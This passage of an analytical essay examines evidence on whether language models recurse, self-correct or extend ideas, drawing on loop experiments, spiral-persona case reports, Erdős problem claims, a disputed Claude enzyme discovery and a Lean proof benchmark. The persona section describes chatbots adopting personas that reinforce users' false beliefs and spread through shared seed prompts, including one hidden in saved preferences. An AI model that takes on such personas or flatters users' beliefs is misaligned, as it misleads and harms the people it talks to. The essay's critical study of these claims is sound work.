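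The model then developed the idea over several cycles. Its formula divides a route's attraction by 1 + τᵞ, where τ is the amount of negative pheromone on the route and γ sets how strongly it repels. If γ is 1, three units of negative pheromone reduce the attraction to a quarter, and a route with none is unaffected. The model analysed a case with two routes, linked the idea to penalties in reinforcement learning, wrote a simulation in Python and then listed four errors in its own code.

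The general idea dates back to at least 2002, when James Montgomery and Marcus Randall proposed "anti-pheromone" for these algorithms to steer the search away from poor solutions. In 2005, biologists reported that real ants of one species mark unrewarding paths with a repellent pheromone. The model could have learned of such work in training or arrived at the idea independently by combining ant algorithms with the familiar notion of a penalty, and we can't tell which from its output. The formula itself may be original, but that would be a much smaller contribution than the idea of a repellent trail.

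The agent also couldn't check whether its idea was new. Szeider gave it a memory and a way to message the operator, but no search engine, so calling the idea new meant at most that the model didn't recall it from elsewhere. The agent couldn't run code either, and its prediction that the new algorithm would fail less often than the standard one came from a thought experiment.

The run is better evidence that the model can initiate work than that it can invent something new. Nobody told it to study ants, formalise its proposal or look for errors in the code. It had written that code in an earlier cycle, so it was also reviewing its own work. Judging the quality of the review would require knowing whether the four errors were real and whether fixing them made the program work.

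### Feeding text back into a model

In a simpler kind of loop, a researcher gives a model its last answer and asks for a better one. DeVilling (2025) did this ten times in a row in *The Mirror Loop*, using GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The 144 sequences covered arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection. In half of them, the model received one outside check after the second round, such as a calculation or a verified fact. The rest had no outside input.

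DeVilling measured change mainly by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, adjusted for length. Without outside input, the average fell 55 per cent, from 0.193 in the early rounds to 0.087 in the later ones. The drop was 84 per cent for Claude, 59 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 37 per cent for Gemini. New three-word sequences also became rare. In arithmetic and code, where answers can be checked, accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly.

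Edit distance measures changes in wording, not ideas. Changing "The answer is 17" to "The answer is 19" alters one character out of 16, a distance of about 0.06, but could correct the answer. Rewording a paragraph gives a large distance even if the meaning stays the same. The distance could also fall because the answer was finished. The flat accuracy suggests that the models weren't usually converging on correct answers, but there was no such check for the explanations and reflections.

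A more serious problem is that DeVilling prompted the models to improve or correct their answer *without adding new information*. A model that follows this instruction will tend to reword its answer, and the models followed it more than 98 per cent of the time, according to the paper. The experiment therefore can't show that models left to review their own work will only reword it. Also, only 9 of GPT-4o-mini's 24 sequences without outside input stopped changing, using a threshold of 0.05 for the average change over three rounds.

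A model can improve its answer without new evidence if the information it already has implies a better one. For example, a model that has written 17 × 24 = 418 can multiply again and get 408. Much reasoning is of this kind. DeVilling argues that a model without new evidence can only rearrange what it has already written. This is true of many factual questions. If a model doesn't know when a treaty was signed, rereading its guess won't help.

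Edit distance rose from 0.148 in the round before the outside check to 0.190 after it, an increase of 28 per cent. This shows that new text disturbed the loop, but the paper doesn't report that accuracy also rose. An irrelevant sentence might have changed the wording about as much. Measuring accuracy after a correct check and after an irrelevant one would show whether the model had used the information.

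Whether an agentic loop settles also depends on its prompt. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the text stayed close to one meaning under some prompts and kept drifting under others. As with looped models, neither result is a sign of deeper reasoning.

In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) studied what it takes to move a model to a new subject or style when its output is repeatedly fed back to it. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini. In append loops, the model continued a text that included all its previous outputs. In replace loops, it saw only its latest output and was told either to paraphrase it or to summarise and negate it. Kaplanski converted recent text from each run into a list of numbers representing its content, grouped similar lists into clusters, and recorded which cluster each run ended in.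 This method measures how similar the texts are but doesn't assess whether they are original or true.

Two undisturbed append runs from the same starting text ended in different clusters about 35 per cent of the time, because the model's word selection is partly random. When Kaplanski inserted 400 tokens from another run of the same kind, that share rose to about 67 per cent, so the insertion accounted for only about 32 of those 67 percentage points. Off-topic text had little or no effect on append loops.

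How often inserted text had a lasting effect depended on how much text the software kept. One version of the append loop kept only the last 12,000 characters, so the insertion usually dropped out within 10 to 15 steps. After a 400-token insertion, 36 per cent of runs moved to a new cluster immediately and were still outside the original one at the end. When the software kept the whole text, about 50 per cent did so after a 400-token insertion, and between 75 and 80 per cent after one of 1,500 tokens.

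Replace loops seemed much easier to redirect, but mainly because the inserted text became the model's next input. When Kaplanski showed the model the inserted text without overwriting the model's own output, only 12 to 32 per cent of runs switched. Much of what looks like a model changing course can therefore come from how the scaffold handles memory.

These loops don't meet the dependence test, because a change of topic after an insertion doesn't show that the model drew the right conclusion from it. They also contain no suspended problem, because the software repeats one instruction. If a model happened to set a problem aside and return to it later, comparing clusters wouldn't reveal this.

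### Correcting errors without outside help

Researchers have disagreed for several years about whether language models can correct their own reasoning without feedback. In 2023, Huang and colleagues argued that the models of the time could not do so reliably. They pointed out that some reported improvements came from experiments where the software used the right answer to decide when the model should stop revising. Kaplanski cites their work among studies showing that repeated refinement can make results worse.

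A review can lower accuracy even if it corrects many errors. Let p be the share of answers that are right at first, a the share of wrong answers that the review corrects, and b the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy after the review is then:

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

If 80 per cent of a model's answers are right, and its review corrects half of the wrong ones but spoils 15 per cent of the right ones, accuracy falls to 78 per cent. The more accurate the first answers are, the more careful the review has to be. When 95 per cent are right, a review that corrects half of the errors must spoil fewer than about 2.6 per cent of the right answers to raise accuracy. An instruction to find and fix errors may push a model to change right answers. Accuracy could therefore stay flat, as in *The Mirror Loop*, because new errors offset real corrections.

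These results concern models that were asked to revise a finished answer. There is better evidence that a reasoning model can correct itself without being asked, while it is still working. The primed Llama model learned to check its work and backtrack in Countdown, and its scores rose even though no one told it which attempts were wrong while it was solving a puzzle. It did get outside feedback during training, which rewarded chains that ended in right answers. A model can therefore learn from feedback to check its work and later do so without any, so anyone asking whether models can correct themselves "without feedback" needs to specify whether they mean during training or while solving a problem.

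Countdown makes this easy to learn because checking an attempt is much simpler than finding a solution. A model that proposes (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 needs only three operations to check whether it gives 32. A model can often repeat a calculation in school arithmetic too, but a dilemma has no such calculation to repeat. Gemma 2 repeated calculations to get past most of the wrong numbers that experimenters planted in its reasoning.

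Li and colleagues' traces fit this account. On the problems that both people and models tried, chains that led to wrong answers contained 71 per cent less verification than chains that led to right ones. This doesn't prove that checking caused the right answers, since models may also check less when they have no way to. That would explain why the models checked so little on ill-structured problems, where wrong answers are harder to identify. The strongest evidence of unprompted self-correction comes from puzzles and arithmetic, so it is a poor guide to whether a model will find a mistake in an open-ended theory.

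## Case reports of recursive chatbots and disputed discoveries

Some people develop an open-ended theory with a chatbot over many conversations, then post the text as evidence that the chatbot recurses. Each report is a single case without repeated trials. Claims that a model has made a scientific discovery are often single cases too, and they raise the same question of whether the model produced something it had not been given. But these claims can include a proof or a DNA sequence that outsiders can check.

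### Prompts meant to trigger recursion

A user of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, described giving three "symbolic artifacts" to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The first contained the formula R(n) = R(n − 1) + Δ(n) and a condition for halting. According to the user, every model interpreted it recursively once and refused to do so a second time. The second had a similar formula and was meant to exceed what the models could interpret. The user reported two rounds of recursion and then a collapse. The third, a control, had the same layout as the second but no recursive formula, and the models only recognised its symbols.

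The user provisionally concluded that symbols can trigger recursion without instructions or cues about meaning. But the formula is itself a cue, because it is standard notation for a series in which each value builds on the last, and the halting condition contains the word "halt". A model that described a process running and then stopping could have been paraphrasing its prompt. The control doesn't rule this out, because a model that only restates its input would also write about recursion in the first two cases and not in the third.

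The same formula could test whether a model uses it, but only with numbers, because without them no answer can be wrong. If R(0) is 2 and Δ(n) is 3n, then R(3) is 2 + 3 + 6 + 9 = 20, and changing R(0) to 5 should change the answer to 23.

The model's refusal to recurse twice is easy to explain if both uses came in one session, because its first reply and the halting condition would have been in its context. If they came in separate sessions, a standard model would have had no record of the first use unless the service had saved some text from it. The user published the inputs and transcripts, so others can repeat the test.

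LessWrong's moderators rejected the post under a rule against work that a language model wrote or heavily assisted. In their standard explanation, they say the site is "inundated" with such submissions, most of them below its standards. They mention dialogues that supposedly demonstrate properties of models, and new terminology for how models work, "often centered around recursiveness, emergence, sentience, consciousness". The rule concerns quality and authorship, so a rejection doesn't refute a particular claim. But the number of submissions suggests that chatbots help many people write such theories, which makes any one of them less remarkable.

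### Spirals and seeds

The largest collection of related cases is Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). Lopez looked through at least hundreds of Reddit accounts and recorded 115 cases in which a chatbot took on a persona that wrote about spirals, consciousness and its own awakening. Most cases started with GPT-4o, many of them around April 2025. Lopez calls a persona parasitic if it harms the user, for example by reinforcing false beliefs, while the user helps it spread. The personas often use the word "recursion", roughly as a synonym for "the Spiral", so they use it in the colloquial sense at most.

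Users and their chatbots share short prompts, called seeds, meant to bring out such a persona in a new conversation. Lopez tried a few and found that they worked about half the time, even with ChatGPT 5. One commenter on the post wrote a new seed that included the line "You MUST recurse" and saved it in Claude's preferences, which the service adds to each conversation. The commenter then sent only "000" and reported that the seed seemed to work. To anyone who saw only the conversation, Claude would seem to have started talking about recursion in response to "000".

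An invented example shows how a user's vocabulary can come back in a more impressive form. Suppose a user writes, "You are not a tool. You are a mirror that remembers itself. Go deeper." The model's reply might contain these phrases:

| User's words | Model's words | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| "not a tool" | "more than an instrument" | used a synonym |
| "a mirror that remembers itself" | "a mirror that has begun to remember" | changed the tense |
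| "go deeper" | "beneath this reflection I find a second" | turned "deeper" into a numbered level |

The user now asks what lies beneath the second reflection. The model reuses its own phrase and describes a third reflection that watches the second. The user saves this and pastes it into a new session, where another model adds a fourth. The layers now seem to exist independently of the user, because the model was the first to mention a reflection.

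The model has added levels using its own earlier words, but nothing in the third reflection follows from what the second one contained. If the user had edited the second reflection into a door, the model could have written about a third door just as easily. This is the same kind of extension as putting "Dan suspects that" in front of a sentence.

Lopez noticed that cases became much more common in early April 2025, soon after OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 27 March, and that people with very different interests ended up with the same themes. Some were upset to find that other users had insights they had thought were their own. This suggests that in many conversations the spirals came from the model rather than from users' prompts. Either a habit acquired in training or the circulation of seeds would explain this, and neither requires the model to examine its own reasoning. Because Lopez searched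 for accounts that fitted the pattern, the cases look more alike than a random sample would. A follow-up, *Persona Parasitology*, calls the discussion so far "fairly descriptive" and asks what the idea of a parasite predicts.

Some personas write in rows of emojis and alchemical symbols. Lopez gave one such message to several models without any context, and many of their translations shared themes such as connection and freedom from constraint. However, Lopez judged their fidelity rather poor, and Kimi K2 read the message as notes about keeping human imagination safe while machines help people think. A secret language isn't needed to explain the overlap, since a picture of a chain suggests restriction to almost any reader. Lopez also thinks the models relied on what the emojis depict.

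### Controls for a transcript

The simplest control is to make the same request in neutral words. The user could ask the model to describe how it produces an answer and then to comment on that description, instead of telling it to gaze into its recursive depths. If the model no longer mentions mirrors and layers, that language probably came from the prompt.

A user could also describe a false structure in the same solemn style, for example that the model's thoughts are tiles that never touch. If the model confirms this as readily as it confirmed the recursion, its agreement is probably not evidence for either description. Lopez observed something similar without an experiment. Some personas reject spiralism, and they seem to mirror the user's own opinion when they do. Shuffling the symbols in the symbol messages would be a similar test. If models still agreed on a translation, they would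 be responding to the individual symbols and not to a message.

The test should run in a fresh session, but opening a new window hasn't guaranteed an empty prompt since 10 April 2025, when ChatGPT gained the ability to remember past chats. Some of the users in Lopez's collection credit this feature with helping their persona emerge. The tester has to switch off memory and remove saved preferences, then repeat the session many times and report every result.

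Finally, a rater who doesn't know which prompt produced which reply should count the correct consequences in each reply that follow from the prompt but do not appear in it. This works only if the structure has consequences that can be right or wrong, which "a mirror that remembers itself" does not. A story about who believes what would work, since the tester could change one belief in the middle and see whether the model's conclusions change to match.

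The transcripts are still good evidence that a model can keep up a persona and a theme through a long conversation, and that a short passage can be enough to pass both on to a different model. Another commenter on Lopez's post reported reproducing a persona in Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi, but said that reasoning models tended to drop it. The posts also document real effects on people, some of them serious. The transcripts don't show that a model can't recurse, because one that writes mystical text about recursion may well be able to recurse when it solves a puzzle.

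### Solutions that already existed

Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of mathematical problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, began cataloguing them on a website in 2023. Some of the original statements were ambiguous, and Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each, according to Quanta Magazine (2026).

A mathematician named Sawhney asked ChatGPT about one of the problems that the site listed as open. "It just told me there was a reference," he told Scientific American. He and Mark Sellke, who had recently joined OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find existing solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to eleven others.

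In October 2025, Sellke announced that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, went further in a post he later deleted, writing that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes Bloom calling this "a dramatic misrepresentation". The Decoder explains that "open" on Bloom's site meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

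Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had "regurgitated" answers from the internet as its own. By Sawhney's account, the model had pointed him to a reference, so that criticism is unfair. Weil, not the model, presented the solutions as new. The search was useful because it found papers that Bloom had missed, but the solutions themselves were reproduced from existing work. If GPT-5 had printed the proofs without the references, they would have looked as original as new ones.

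Scientific American reports that AI tools have since helped reclassify about 100 Erdős problems as solved. Most of this help was also literature search, but in many cases models combined known theorems into new or improved solutions, often in dialogue with a mathematician. A previously unpublished combination is an extension, even if every theorem in it was already known.

### An enzyme system with a disputed history

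On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a finding that Claude had made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the company's biologists had told Claude to search an enormous DNA database for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents, copies of Claude that could plan and carry out tasks, worked for 21 hours. They gathered more than 200,000 genes and picked 20 to examine more closely, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. One agent noticed a series of repeated DNA sequences beside one of the genes and filed a report.

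Earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, but Anthropic said Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the larger system around it, including the repeats and a protein of unknown function (The Indian Express, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). Human scientists did the laboratory work. They put the repeats into *E. coli* bacteria and confirmed that these produced small RNA molecules, but they haven't shown that the enzyme is active (Perfil, *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*). The system's purpose is unknown, and the results have not been peer reviewed.

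Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently completed his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, calls it "essentially the same finding" as his own unpublished work. In elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, he says his team identified the sequences in 2022, four years before the announcement. He also says Claude had access to his thesis manuscript, the laboratory's shared folders and his emails with collaborators. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he said the team had been sharing its research with Claude.

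Mestre says he cannot prove that Anthropic took his work. His drafts may have reached the model through its training data, but he thinks it more likely that the company's scientists knew more beforehand, and directed the search more closely, than the announcement suggests. The agent may also have found the repeats independently.

Anthropic's preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, offers some evidence for independent discovery. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report that, in the session transcripts, Claude examined the DNA directly and recognised the unusual repeats. They link this to internal signals in the model that respond to repeated DNA. A model with a general sensitivity to repetition wouldn't need to have read Mestre's drafts to notice the repeats. But the drafts could still have made it more likely to find this gene interesting.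 The researchers were also studying their own employer's model.

Anthropic could test this by repeating the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre first gave Claude his material. It could also insert artificial repeats beside other genes and see whether the agents report them. Success would show that the agents can find such patterns without having read about them, but not that they did so in this case.

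People partly directed the search. Choosing reverse transcriptases narrowed it considerably, and Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. But if the prompt asked only for interesting examples, the agent still had to recognise that the repeats mattered.

Claude may have extended what it was given even though Mestre found the result first. Extension requires that nobody supplied the result to Claude, but other people may already have known it. Claude's report was an extension if Mestre's drafts never reached it and nobody steered it to the repeats. The same report would be reproduction if Claude was drawing on his drafts.

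### Proofs that software can check

After the confusion over open problems, Bloom helped build a stricter test. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents 68 conjectures that Bloom selected for their difficulty and interest from the 652 problems still open on his site in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check.

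Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, describes how models are tested. The Lean statements of 50 conjectures came from a library maintained by Google DeepMind. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, used AI to write the rest, which Bloom reviewed. The model gets mathematical software and 476,000 papers dated up to 2022, but no internet access. It has one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A separate program then checks that the proof is valid and proves exactly the given statement.

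Epoch AI tested five models. Only a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved anything, and it solved two problems. Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with the same model, often with larger budgets. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists the solutions from all the attempts together:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
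| 74 | disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The other 63 problems remained unsolved, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 repeatedly, so luck is an unlikely explanation for those two.

By 29 October 2026, the number of solved problems had risen to 17. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI, which had released over 700 proofs that month. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof may contain errors. Software can check the Lean proofs, but mathematicians have to read the others.

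Even a valid Lean proof doesn't show that a result is new. In August 2026, nobody knew of a solution to any of the 68 problems, and the latest published training cutoff among the models Epoch AI had tested was June 2026. A solution could still have been overlooked, as the events of October 2025 showed, but this is less likely here because Bloom chose problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Extension is by far the best explanation for at least Astra's five solutions.

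A failure in this test is harder to interpret, because a model could find the right argument and still run out of money before formalising it. An OpenAI model had earlier resolved another Erdős problem, on unit distances, with an 18-page written proof. Translating that result into Lean took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because Lean's library lacked a theorem the proof relied on.

A Lean proof lets us verify that a later step depends on an earlier result, which an ordinary chain of thought does not, because the checker rejects the proof if someone deletes a result that a later step uses. This test applies to the finished proof, not to how the model found it. Evidence of recursion would have to come from the record of the model's work, which Epoch AI has published for some attempts. The scaffold also lets the model delegate tasks to subagents, so the software, rather than the model, may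 keep track of a suspended problem.

### What a record has to contain

To show that a model extended what it was given, one has to compare its result with what it already had. The record must therefore include the complete input, meaning the prompt, saved memory, files, tools and any messages from people during the work. It should also include the training data's cutoff date and whether the company trained on users' private material. Epoch AI's test meets most of these requirements. The enzyme dispute is about the two that outsiders can't check, the training data and the amount of human direction. Posts about recursive personas often omit even the opening prompt. One reader of Lopez's post asked to see full message histories because it wasn't clear whether the strange replies had followed one prompt or days of conversation.

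The record should also include the failures. Listing Astra's five solutions without the cost of all the attempts would give a very different impression. For the enzyme search, knowing what happened to the other 19 candidates would help show how well the agents usually recognise something important. Epoch AI complained in September that the most impressive mathematical results had come from inside AI companies, which had disclosed little about their methods.

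Someone independent then has to check whether the result is right and whether it already existed. Bloom could check whether solutions to the Erdős problems already existed because he knew the field and the list. Checking whether a result is right is often much slower in biology than in mathematics. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* observes that most of the recent discoveries made with AI have been in areas where verification is relatively fast. The known successes are therefore weak evidence of how well models extend ideas that are hard to check.

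A result can satisfy all these requirements and still fail the initiation test. Astra found the counterexample to Erdős problem 74, but Bloom chose the problem, Epoch AI asked for a proof or disproof, and the software kept Astra working until it succeeded or reached a limit. Physics World reports that Erdős problem 1196 was solved after a person named Price prompted a language model directly, so a person started that work too.

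The enzyme agent came closer to initiating its discovery. Gustavo Sudre, a professor at King's College London, points out that it received only a broad direction and had to judge what was interesting, but it had still been told to look for something unusual. Astra would have been a clearer case of initiating a discovery if, while proving problem 126, it had noticed that one of its lemmas also settled a question nobody had mentioned, and had written out that proof too.

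Initiation can also occur without extension. Lopez believes GPT-4o sometimes produced a spiral persona without the user trying to elicit one. If so, the persona did better on the initiation test than Astra did with its proofs, even if nothing it wrote about recursion followed from its earlier writing.
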